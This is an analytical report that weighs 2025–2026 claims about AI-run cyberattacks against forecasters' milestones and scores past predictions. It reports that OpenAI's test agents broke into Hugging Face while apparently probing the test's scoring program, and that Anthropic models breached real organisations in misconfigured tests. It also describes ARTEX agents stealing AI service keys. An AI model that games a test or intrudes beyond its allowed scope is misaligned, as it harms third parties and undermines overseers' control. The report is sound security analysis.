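The evidence for Chinese involvement was also mostly private. Klein cited similarities to earlier Chinese operations and targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American service whose owner could watch them, and suggested they wanted people to notice. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said China did not support hacking. How autonomous the campaign was does not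 depend on whether the attackers worked for China.

Official bodies have added little independent evidence. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", a more cautious label than Anthropic's. But the committee's letter inviting Anthropic to testify relied on the company's own account. The hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), shows that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, appeared before two of the committee's subcommittees on 17 December. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, later listed the campaign and attributed it to an actor with a "likely China nexus". Its entry appears to follow Anthropic's report throughout.

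In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic now described the campaign as "suspected state-sponsored". The company said that the campaign's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that people still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had taken. This time it published indicators of compromise, according to Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026). The newer cases make the 2025 account more believable, but Anthropic reported those too.

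### Which milestones the campaign met

If Anthropic's account is accurate, the campaign met the exploitation milestone. In that account, Claude found a real flaw, wrote an exploit and used it to enter a target's systems, while the operator reviewed and approved the work but did none of the technical work. The main reservation is that Anthropic published none of the code, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the exploit came from existing tools or whether an operator had to correct it.

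The account does not show that the discovery milestone was met. Anthropic wrote that Claude discovered vulnerabilities in the targets' systems, but did not name the software or say whether the flaws were new. A request forgery flaw can be unique to one company's website, and finding one there would not meet the milestone.

The campaign did not meet the intrusion milestone, because people made decisions throughout it. They chose the victims, built the scaffold, checked Claude's findings and controlled the move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in. According to Klein, Claude waited for a person to respond after reconnaissance, so an attack would have stopped there if nobody had. The operators controlled Claude less closely later, when it could create a hidden account and download data before it next needed approval.

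Anthropic closed the group's accounts as it found them during a ten-day investigation, but the group still broke into a handful of organisations.

A forecast that AI would do most of the hands-on work in a real espionage campaign by the end of 2025 would have been right, if Anthropic's evidence is reliable, but a forecast that AI would carry out an intrusion without human decisions would have been wrong. Vaguer predictions of AI-powered attacks, including one by the security executive Kevin Mandia, are harder to score because whether they came true depends on how much of an attack AI must run for it to count as AI-powered.

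## Intrusions in 2026 with no person directing each step

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, people approved the break-ins and decided which stolen data to keep. During 2026, Google, OpenAI, the FBI and several European agencies described attacks in which people did less, and some announced an attack as the first of its kind. The attacks differed in whether anyone intended them, how much a person directed them and how well the victims had protected themselves.

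### Criminals with a zero-day exploit

On 11 May 2026, Google announced a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular administration tool. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), well-known criminals were planning together to use it widely.

The flaw was a logic error. The tool's developer had built in an exception to the rule requiring a second step, based on a mistaken assumption about what the tool could trust. A fuzzer would miss such a flaw because it causes no crash. Google said language models were increasingly able to work out what a developer had intended and notice where the code didn't match that intent.

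Google inferred AI's part from the exploit, a Python script with tutorial-like comments, detailed help menus and an invented severity score for the flaw. Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used a model to help find the flaw and turn it into an attack, though it did not think the model was its own Gemini. These features are good evidence that a model wrote much of the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then had a model write a very similar script. They also don't show how much a person corrected the model's work, so the case does not establish that the exploitation milestone was reached.

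It is also uncertain why the planned attack did not happen. Google said only that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use, but The Next Web reported as fact that the discovery had prevented the attack. The criminals also faced other obstacles. They had made errors in implementing the exploit, and it worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password.

On 7 May, four days before Google's announcement, another attacker left an AI agent to work largely by itself. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered a record of the session. The agent, which used a DeepSeek model, picked a known flaw in a tool for building AI applications, downloaded a public exploit and tried to use it. Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the operator after the initial task, though the operator may have given some. The agent did not write the exploit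 itself, so the session also falls short of the exploitation milestone.

Between April and June, Google's incident-response company Mandiant investigated an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal other organisations' credentials. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in under six hours with a coding chatbot and a set of instructions for agents. The agents managed the scanning and fixed problems as they arose, and the attacker compromised thousands of credentials. Google said in September that it had seen no "fully autonomous" attacks, so its standard was evidently strict enough to exclude this campaign, which agents largely ran once a person had set it up.

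### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

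OpenAI's staff had set up a hacking exercise and the system that ran it, but they had not chosen the target of the attack, and no criminal or spy was behind it. OpenAI did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until a week after the attack ended, so its staff could hardly have been approving the steps. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

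This makes the break-in the strongest case for the intrusion milestone, which does not require anyone to have intended the attack. It is also better documented than any criminal case of the year, because the victim, the developer and an outside investigator all gave accounts. But it does not fulfill predictions that criminals or governments would use AI to run whole intrusions, because no attacker was using the agents.

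In November, Otto reported on what Google's analysts believed was the first attack that AI had run from end to end. He also mentioned the Hugging Face break-in of four months earlier. Google's case could be the first only if a break-in with no human attacker behind it, like the one at Hugging Face, doesn't count as an attack.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

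### ARTEX and the FBI's alert

ARTEX, a free program for testing an organisation's defences with AI agents, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. The FBI issued an alert about it on 13 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the targets included banks, governments, defence companies and healthcare providers. Some attackers went from initial targeting to privileged access, such as administrator rights, in under three hours. The FBI considered ARTEX particularly effective against systems that organisations tend to neglect, such as supplier portals and old services.

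ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to models from other suppliers. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which were capable, cheap and had no visible safeguards against this use. The developer withdrew the program on 8 October, saying it was only for authorised testing, but copies and a paid version stayed in circulation. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, Check Point Research, part of a security company, found 2,557 systems that had hosted the program's control panel.

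The operator supplies the target and the objective and, according to Shivam, can also watch the agents through the control panel and intervene. Attacks with the same software could therefore differ greatly in autonomy, since an operator might redirect the agents every few minutes or leave them to steal data overnight. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* quotes the FBI as saying that attackers used ARTEX to automate "multiple phases" of intrusions, from reconnaissance to data theft. That wording does not rule out human decisions between phases.

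Some press reports counted attempted break-ins as successful ones. In October a group that Microsoft described as aligned with China attacked ConnectWise, a supplier of IT-management software, and used the AI hacking tool ARTEX to try to get into the Microsoft 365 systems of ConnectWise's customers. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the attack had enabled access to more than 2,250 of them. The FBI reported only "attempted authentication" against that number, according to Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026). The security company Huntress identified at least 162 systems that the group had compromised, about 7%, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

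Accounts of Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, also conflict. The Vanguard USA reported that the group had used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. iAfrica, citing the security company CrowdStrike, reported that it had targeted more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, or under 5%. Google's Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age that the wider reach of such campaigns would probably make up for any fall in success rates.

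Only a small share of the attacks succeeded, but those did considerable damage. An attacker who combined ARTEX with Claude Code agents attacked three South Korean banks and exposed personal data on about 67,000 people. South Korean police also arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. Most of those attacks were carried out with ARTEX, and the suspects allegedly stole about 8.2 million records. Police may eventually have better evidence than any security company of how autonomous the attacks were, because they can question the suspects and examine their computers.

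Attackers also found ways to run agents without paying for them. Google had named the cost of the best models and computing power as one of the main barriers to using AI in attacks. Between 3 October and 5 November, decoy systems run by Amazon recorded ARTEX agents stealing keys to AI services. The attackers then used the stolen keys to run the models that searched for more keys, The Vanguard USA reported. Someone had to start this operation, but it could then continue without the operator's money.

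### What Google reported about exploit_agent

Three days after the FBI's alert, Google published *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, its report on exploit_agent. The framework built its exploits from published patches, so it targeted n-days, which are vulnerabilities that have already been disclosed. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google thought attackers might find this more efficient than hunting for zero-days, because there is a finite amount of material to examine.

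Attacks on PaperCut, a print-management product, had already shown how little time defenders may get. Attackers exploited two flaws in it as zero-days in late August. Once the flaws were public, security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign hit hundreds of organisations, probably also using exploits built with language models. In one case, according to Riley, the attackers went from initial access to administrator rights over the whole network within minutes. The speed of these attacks does not establish whether a person or a model was choosing the steps.

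Google mainly claimed that attackers had automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop for the first time". Otto's account extended this to every stage of the intrusion, including those after a successful exploit. Google found scripts for later stages on the server, but they do not show that the framework ran them unattended. Google also described complete automation as still to come, and suspected that such operations would keep becoming more autonomous, "approaching fully agentic intrusions", according to Infosecurity Magazine.

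In a short public announcement titled *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, Google wrote that attackers' systems went from a software update to an attack "all without human involvement". The announcement does not cover what happened after the attack began, so its claim is narrower than its title suggests.

Descriptions of the exploitation stage also differed. Vanderlee spoke of unauthorised access to organisations. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, more cautiously told Information Age that the system could go from a patch to "an attempted break-in" without a person steering each step. Costello's claim requires less evidence, because a system can attempt a break-in without succeeding.

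Google did not say how many victims there were or show that the framework's exploits had produced the stolen data, which the operator could have obtained by guessing passwords. Help Net Security reported that the framework was labeled a "pilot" in a configuration file comment, so the operator may still have been testing it. Another script removed webshells left by rival attackers, so the operator seems to have expected to find websites that others had already broken into, which are probably easy targets.

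### The Swiss cases and reports from Italy and Britain

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is separate from the British agency of the same name. In May 2026, its *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026) still described the scale of autonomous AI attacks as unclear. On 24 November, the agency announced the country's first confirmed cases in *Hot topics* (2026). The notice said that attackers had acted "with the assistance of an AI agent" and had compromised the victims' systems in every case known so far.

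Two days later the agency's director, Florian Schütz, said there had been five attacks, four of them successful. Three targeted critical infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The agency did not explain why the count had changed, but a fifth, failed attack may have been reported between the two dates.

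The Swiss success rate of four in five can't be compared directly with the 7% in the ConnectWise case, because Huntress counted systems that the attackers tried to enter, while the Swiss count covers attacks that someone noticed and reported. An organisation that repels an automated attack may never learn that an AI agent was behind it, so failures are probably missing from the Swiss total.

The Swiss agency has less commercial interest in the story than Google, so its confirmation is valuable. However, it did not name the victims or the attackers, and it mentioned ARTEX and a similar tool, CyberStrikeAI, only as examples of available tools. "Assistance" could also mean anything from an agent that scanned for weaknesses to one that ran the whole attack.

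Italy's national incident-response team made a stronger claim about autonomy. It said that, in cases it had observed itself, autonomous agents had broken into many systems within a few hours. It described agents that worked in parallel without human input, adapted within seconds and combined software flaws with stolen credentials. A person could still have chosen the targets beforehand, and The Hacker News gives no number of victims for the Italian cases.

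Britain's NCSC, which had judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely in the period to 2027, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports rise in AI-driven attacks* summarises the agency's explanation that attackers mostly exploited weak passwords and poorly protected connections between programs, which organisations had left in place for years. They were not using new vulnerabilities, or known ones that victims had failed to patch. These attacks can disrupt a business, but they take less skill than the ones many forecasters of AI hacking had in mind.

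### Google's count of exploited zero-days

Google counted eight exploited zero-days a month in 2025, 11 a month earlier in 2026, and 22 in August. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the August figure. If zero-days turned up independently at an average of 11 a month, any given month would have a 0.2% chance of 22 or more, and the chance of at least one such month between January and August would be under 2%.

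But attackers often need several zero-days for one attack, as they did with the two PaperCut flaws, so a few campaigns can raise a month's total considerably. Vulnerability disclosures and exploits in general also nearly doubled between January and August, according to Help Net Security, so more people were finding flaws, with or without AI.

The monthly zero-day count is also a poor measure of the attacks officials were describing by November. Those attacks relied on n-days, stolen credentials and bad configuration, none of which adds to the count, so attacks by AI agents could increase tenfold while it stayed at 22.

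### The events against the milestones

The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest case of an intrusion without human decisions, but nobody intended it. In the other cases, someone presumably wanted the attack, and it is harder to establish how much that person decided.

| | Criminal zero-day (May) | Hugging Face (July) | ARTEX intrusions (from August) | exploit_agent (November) | Swiss cases (November) |
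|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Discovery milestone** | Possibly met; AI probably helped | Not established by the break-in alone | Not established | Not met; vendors had already fixed the flaws | Not established |
| **Exploitation milestone** | Not established | Not established by the break-in alone | Probably met for simple flaws | Met if any of its exploits worked | Not established |
| **Intrusion milestone** | No known intrusion | Met, on the published accounts | Possibly met; operators could intervene | Not established | Not established |
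| **Human intent** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Presumably |
| **Human steps** | Planned the campaign; share of technical work unknown | Set up the test | Chose the target and objective | Set up the framework and probably chose the targets | Unknown |
| **Target difficulty** | Popular tool, but the attacker needed a valid login | An established technology company | Often neglected systems | Web applications without the latest patch | Unknown; two operators of critical infrastructure among the victims |
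| **Quality of evidence** | Google's analysis of the code | Accounts from the victim, the developer and an outside investigator | FBI, police and several security companies, with conflicting counts | Google's analysis of one exposed server | Official confirmation with few details |

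## Security companies' yearly predictions of AI-powered attacks

By late 2026, attackers were using AI in ways that security companies had been predicting for nearly a decade. Some predictions were years too early, and a few were close to right. One careful forecast expected the most autonomous attacks later than they arrived.

### The 2017 surveys and the Finnish forecast

In July 2017 the security company Cylance surveyed 100 people at Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas. Cylance's *Black Hat Attendees See AI as Double-Edged Sword* (2017) reported that 62% saw a "high possibility" that hackers could use AI for attacks, and placed this result under a heading about the next 12 months. Others made the claim stronger when they repeated it. TelecomTV's *"Weaponised AI" will be used to carry out cyber attacks* reported that 62% of experts believed AI would be "a primary means"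 of attack within a year.

That December, Schick (2017) reported that another security company, Webroot, had surveyed more than 400 experts in the United States and Japan. Over 91% worried that they would soon face AI attacks. Neither survey defined an AI attack.

Five years later, *The security threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (Aksela, Marchal et al., 2022) still found little evidence of such attacks outside research. The only cases it considered certain involved impersonation, such as faked voices on the phone. People had suspected AI in two 2019 incidents, at the job-booking service TaskRabbit and at Instagram, but the report called this conjecture.

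Aksela and colleagues worked for the Finnish company WithSecure and wrote the report for Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency. Unlike the surveys, it set out a timeline with reasons:

- **Within two years,** attackers would use AI to deceive people and steal passwords. Companies had already built speech and text generators for legitimate purposes, and social media supplied plenty of data about potential victims.
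- **In two to five years,** they would use it to gather information, avoid detection and find vulnerabilities. Good data about networks and attacks was scarce, but research on fixing bugs might produce tools that attackers could reuse.
- **After more than five years,** AI would plan whole campaigns and control malware. The model would have to fit inside the malware, run on the victim's computer and learn by trial and error, which defenders would notice.

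The first prediction was safe because such cases already existed. The second probably came true in May 2026, when Google announced a criminal zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The third set too late a date, because attackers were using ARTEX's planning agents less than four years after the forecast.

The reasoning behind the third prediction failed because attackers did not need to put the model inside the malware. They ran it on their own computers or a supplier's and sent commands to the victim's machine over the network. Trial and error also proved practical against poorly defended systems. The report came out two weeks after ChatGPT, and the main obstacle it described for large language models was that they were too big to hide on a victim's machine. The forecast may still prove right if "autonomous malware" means only software that carries its own model.

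Aksela and colleagues also expected governments to adopt AI attacks before criminals did. Public reports don clearly show that order, since Anthropic reported a criminal using its model inside victims' networks three months before it reported a state-sponsored group doing so. WithSecure's press release for the report, *AI security innovations needed to keep pace with cyber attacks* (2022), came closer to what happened than the report itself, with a bolder prediction that AI would plan and carry out campaigns within five years.

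### Google's annual forecasts and Gartner's percentages

Google's cloud division publishes a security forecast every November. For 2024, it expected attackers to use language models in phishing and other deception. TechRepublic's *Google Cloud’s Cybersecurity Trends to Watch in 2024 Include Generative AI-Based Attacks* reports that Google Cloud also expected criminals to sell access to such models on underground forums. For 2025, Google Cloud predicted further attacks of this kind, including "vishing", which is phishing by telephone.

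Google sometimes described the threat without exaggerating it. According to Computing's *Google Cloud launches 2025 cybersecurity forecast*, Stuart McKenzie of Google's Mandiant consulting business said at the launch that the industry was "still very early on in attacker use of AI". Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* supports his assessment, reporting that in early 2025 attackers used generative AI mainly to work more productively.

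The forecast for 2026 went much further. According to Campus Technology's *Google Cloud Report* (2025), it predicted that attackers would move from experimenting with AI to using it routinely and at every stage of an attack. The article appeared on 6 November 2025, a week before Anthropic published its account of the espionage campaign.

Greenberg (2024), writing for Google Cloud, said the company based the 2025 edition of its forecast on trends it was already seeing. A forecast that a trend will continue for another year is usually right, but it gives little warning of a sudden change. Google also supplied much of the evidence about attacks in 2026, so it was partly judging its own forecasts. This is less of a problem because the FBI and several European agencies reported similar changes.

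Gartner, a market research company, predicted in a forecast of security spending that generative AI would be involved in 17% of cyberattacks and data leaks by 2027 (Gartner, 2024). It later predicted that AI agents would halve the time needed to exploit exposed accounts by the same year (Gartner, 2025).

Whether Gartner's 17% is right depends on what "involve" means. Suppose investigators examine 1,000 attacks. In 300 of them the attacker used a chatbot to improve an email, and in 20 others an agent ran commands on the victim's network. AI was involved in 32% of the attacks if both kinds count and 2% if only the second does, so Gartner's figure could be far too low or far too high. The prediction about exposed accounts can't be checked without an agreed starting time and a method of measurement.

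### Mandia's one-year prediction

Kevin Mandia, the founder of Mandiant, predicted at a conference in April 2025 that an attack enabled by AI agents was a year away, according to Axios' *Mandiant founder warns of AI-powered cyberattacks* (2025). He expected criminals to carry out the first one, because new kinds of attack tend to start out sloppy and governments take more time. He thought they would use a less controlled model than those of OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the victims might never learn that AI was responsible.

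Four months later, Anthropic reported the criminal who had used Claude Code for extortion. Mandia was right about the timing and the kind of attacker but apparently wrong about the model. However, another criminal may have carried out an earlier attack with a private model without anyone noticing, as Mandia had expected.

Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos told Axios that criminals might already be able to carry out AI-powered attacks, but that many had no reason to because easier methods were still profitable. His explanation also fits later events, since the agents of 2026 often attacked weak passwords and neglected systems, though attackers adopted AI while the old methods still worked.

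Neil Thacker of Netskope, another security company, had predicted that the first data breach driven by an AI agent would happen in 2026. After Anthropic's espionage report, he said he was "slightly annoyed" that it had happened in 2025. LevelBlue admitted in its *Predictions 2026* that yearly security predictions "tend to all sound the same", and predicted a surge in attacks by AI agents.

Some newer predictions cannot be judged yet. Around March 2026, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told CyberScoop that models might produce exploits as good as EternalBlue within a year. The US National Security Agency developed EternalBlue, and after it leaked in 2017, attackers used it in the very damaging WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks. At about the same time as Stamos, Mandia, who was starting a new AI security company, told Axios that in five years AI agents would carry out attacks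 without human involvement.

### How the predictions turned out

The table covers predictions by security companies, market analysts and senior people in the industry about attackers' use of AI. It includes only those with a deadline or period, which excludes Webroot's prediction for "soon". All three Google forecasts are included, not just the successful one. Outcomes are as of late November 2026.

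| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Deadline | Testable? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance survey, July 2017 | "High possibility" of hackers using AI | Mid-2018 | No, a possibility cannot fail | In 2022, impersonation was still the only certain use |
| Aksela and colleagues, December 2022 | Deception first, then flaw-finding, then self-planned campaigns | 2024, 2027 and later | Mostly | First two right or probably right; third too slow |
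| Google Cloud, for 2024 | More phishing with AI; models sold to criminals | End of 2024 | Direction only | Plausible, and already under way |
| Gartner, August 2024 | Generative AI in 17% of attacks and leaks | 2027 | Only with an agreed definition | Open |
| Google Cloud, for 2025 | More AI in phishing and telephone fraud | End of 2025 | Direction only | Plausible, but agents inside networks were the bigger change |
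| Gartner, March 2025 | Time to exploit accounts halves | 2027 | Only with an agreed starting time | Open |
| Mandia in Axios, April 2025 | Attack enabled by AI agents | About April 2026 | Mostly | Right; model apparently wrong |
| Google Cloud's forecast, for 2026 | Routine use of AI at every stage | End of 2026 | Partly, "routine" is vague | Broadly right |
| Thacker of Netskope, for 2026 | First data breach driven by an AI agent | End of 2026 | Mostly | Happened early, in 2025 |
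| LevelBlue, for 2026 | Surge in attacks by AI agents | End of 2026 | Direction only | Broadly right |
| Stamos in CyberScoop, about March 2026 | Models may produce exploits like EternalBlue | About March 2027 | Weakly, because of "may" | Open |
| Mandia in Axios, about March 2026 | Agents attack without people in the loop | About 2031 | Partly | Open |

This sample is not random, and its biggest gap makes the forecasters look more accurate. It includes no predictions from 2018 to 2021, when any prediction of imminent attacks by AI agents would have failed. A late 2019 survey by the research company Forrester, which Aksela and colleagues cite, found that over 80% of decision-makers were concerned about AI attacks and thought they might become common in the "near future", again with no deadline.

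### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware

Some companies also exaggerated how much attackers were already using AI. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper dated 10 April 2025, that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a security vendor.

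The paper classified criminal groups rather than individual attacks, so if it classified a group as using AI, it counted every attack by that group. A gang that used a chatbot to translate one ransom note and then carried out 300 attacks by hand would have added 300 to the total.

The exact figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 of 2,811 attacks. The tables in the paper show where these numbers came from:

| Groups | Attacks in 2024 |
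|---|---|
| LockBit, RansomHub, Akira, ALPHV, BlackBasta, Cactus, DragonForce and Funksec | 2,272 |
| Play and Medusa | 539 |
| All ten | 2,811 |

The percentage is therefore eight groups' share of the attacks by ten groups, not a share of all ransomware attacks. Another table's heading calls all ten groups "AI Associated", which would make the share 100%. The paper also says that the ten groups accounted for almost 80% of all ransomware attacks, which is a different claim with nearly the same number.

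The evidence that the eight groups used AI was mostly poor. For four of them, which carried out three-quarters of the 2,272 attacks, the paper cited advisories from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) found that none of these advisories mentioned AI. For Akira, the paper's evidence about 2024 was a prediction about 2025, from a web page whose title described the group as "poised" to launch AI attacks that year. The best support was a study of Funksec by Check Point Research, but Funksec carried out only 74 of the attacks, or 2.6% of the total.

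The paper also treated ordinary features of malware as signs of AI. It attributed LockBit's encryption of files at night and on weekends to AI models, although a simple timer can schedule this. It also described WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered.

The figure circulated for months before it drew much criticism. In September 2025, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, reported that AI had powered 80.83% of the attacks and said the statistic "isn't theoretical". Kevin Beaumont, who soon also criticised Anthropic's espionage report, attacked the paper in late October. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes his argument that incident-response companies kept finding the same ways in, mainly misused credentials and unpatched devices. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins said he had laughed even harder when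 he read the methods.

MIT Sloan withdrew the paper. It also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. Beaumont's objection to the method was sound, but he also made the riskier claim that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". Anthropic had already reported a criminal using AI for extortion, though the criminal threatened to publish the victims' files rather than lock them.

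### Why companies predict too much, and what can be said for them

A company that sells protection against AI attacks benefits when customers expect them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosec Pros* noted that Cylance, which ran the 2017 survey, sold protection based on AI. Safe Security and Mandia's new company had similar interests, though McKenzie's caution shows that vendors don't always exaggerate.

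Security companies also have more incentive to predict too many attacks than too few. Customers may blame a company that failed to warn them of an attack, but few check last year's warnings. If a forecast doesn't define "AI-powered", the company can count anything from a well-written phishing email to an agent that runs a break-in as fulfilling the prediction. Because companies publish new forecasts each year, they can also repeat a failed prediction with a later date.

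The best defence of these forecasts is that they are meant to make people prepare. Greenberg says that Google publishes its forecast for this reason, and a warning can be useful even if the attack probably won't happen. For example, if a hospital faces a 5% chance of an attack that would cost it €2 million, its expected loss is €100,000, so any measure that would prevent the attack is worth buying for less than that.

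Computer Weekly's *Finish government to bolster spending on cyber AI defences* reported that Finland's government planned to raise spending on cyber defence by 30% to €280 million in 2024, and to align new security measures closely with the Traficom report. The government had not yet decided how much would go towards AI.

But this defence does not justify vague forecasts. The hospital needs the 5% to decide how much to spend, and "high possibility" doesn't give it that figure. It also needs to know what to buy. In the Cylance survey, people's most common worry about their own organisations was patching and updating software, named by 39%. Attackers in 2026 used AI to exploit unpatched software, weak passwords and neglected systems, so an organisation that had spent money fixing those problems in 2017 would also have been better prepared for AI attacks.

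Preparation could also make a correct forecast look wrong by preventing the predicted attack. That probably did not happen after 2017. Aksela and colleagues attributed the lack of AI attacks to immature technology, missing data and skills, and the continued success of ordinary methods, which gave attackers little reason to change.

### Whether 2025 and 2026 proved the early predictions right

Suppose a company had announced every August from 2017 to 2024 that it was 90% sure an AI agent would work inside victims' networks within a year. If Anthropic's extortion case of 2025 counts as the event, the company was wrong seven times and right once. It could still advertise that it had predicted the attack, but its average Brier score would be 0.71, where lower is better. A rival that gave a 10% chance every year would have scored 0.11, despite being badly wrong in the year the attack happened.

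The events of 2025 and 2026 confirm the general idea that attackers would adopt AI once it was useful to them. But they do little to vindicate the 2017 surveys' forecast, which covered only the following 12 months. The language models that eventually made such attacks practical did not yet exist.

Mandia's 2025 prediction deserves more credit because he gave a short deadline, said who would attack first, and was right about both. But it is only one success, and he made the prediction when companies were already building agents that could run commands. By then, forecasters more often expected too little of AI than too much. Thacker's date was a year late, and Aksela and colleagues had predicted that AI would not plan its own campaigns until after 2027.

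## The UK National Cyber Security Centre's assessments, 2024 to 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, uses fixed phrases that each stand for a range of probabilities, whereas security companies rarely attach a probability to their yearly predictions. It published assessments of AI's effect on cyberattacks in January 2024 and May 2025, and added further forecasts during 2026. Its analysts draw on classified intelligence as well as public sources, so they may have known of attacks that outsiders did not. Pat McFadden, the minister who launched the second assessment, said the government was declassifying it, according to Tech Monitor.

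### The probability yardstick

The phrases come from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for British intelligence analysts. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives these approximate ranges:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
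| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements are not based on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. Analysts can also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on how good their information is and how fast the situation is changing. Neither NCSC assessment includes such a rating, so readers can't tell whether "unlikely" is based on strong intelligence or very little.

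An earlier version of the scale, shown in Omand's *Science advice and the management of risk in government and business* (2010), defined the phrases differently, with "unlikely" meaning 15–20% and "realistic possibility" meaning 25–50%. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reported that people who took his quiz disagreed more about the meaning of "realistic possibility" than about any other phrase in the quiz.

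Journalists sometimes change the NCSC's probability terms. In May 2025, the NCSC wrote that AI would "almost certainly" improve attackers' ability to exploit known vulnerabilities by 2027. Tech Monitor reported that it would "likely" do so, which lowers the probability on the yardstick from at least 95% to between 55% and 75%.

### January 2024: small gains for most attackers

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* covered the two years from January 2024. Its main judgement was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks, though unevenly. A table set out how much each type of attacker would gain, on a scale that rises from "minimal uplift" to "moderate uplift", then "uplift", then "significant uplift".

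| | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reconnaissance** | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| **Deception, phishing, passwords** | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| **Malware and exploits** | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
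| **Movement inside a network** | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| **Theft of data** | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC expected AI to help mainly with deception. It thought vulnerability research, exploit development and movement inside networks would still rely on human expertise in the near term, and that any limited gains there would highly likely go to already capable attackers. This is hard to reconcile with the table, which gives novices a larger gain in malware and exploits than it gives organised criminals. The NCSC may have meant that skilled groups would build AI tools and sell them to novices, since it predicted such sales elsewhere in the assessment.

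The judgement about data theft held up best. The NCSC said it was highly likely that AI's ability to summarise data quickly would help attackers pick out valuable material. In both cases that Anthropic reported in 2025, attackers used Claude to sort the stolen data.

The row on movement inside networks was the least accurate. Claude helped attackers move through networks in both of those cases. Two cases are too few to measure the average gain across all attackers, but "minimal" and "no uplift" look too low for a period that ran to January 2026.

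The NCSC said "more advanced uses" of AI were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". No public evidence from 2024 contradicts this, but the forecast covered only about 11 months and the NCSC did not list the uses it meant. If "unlikely" is taken as 30%, the middle of its range, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better.

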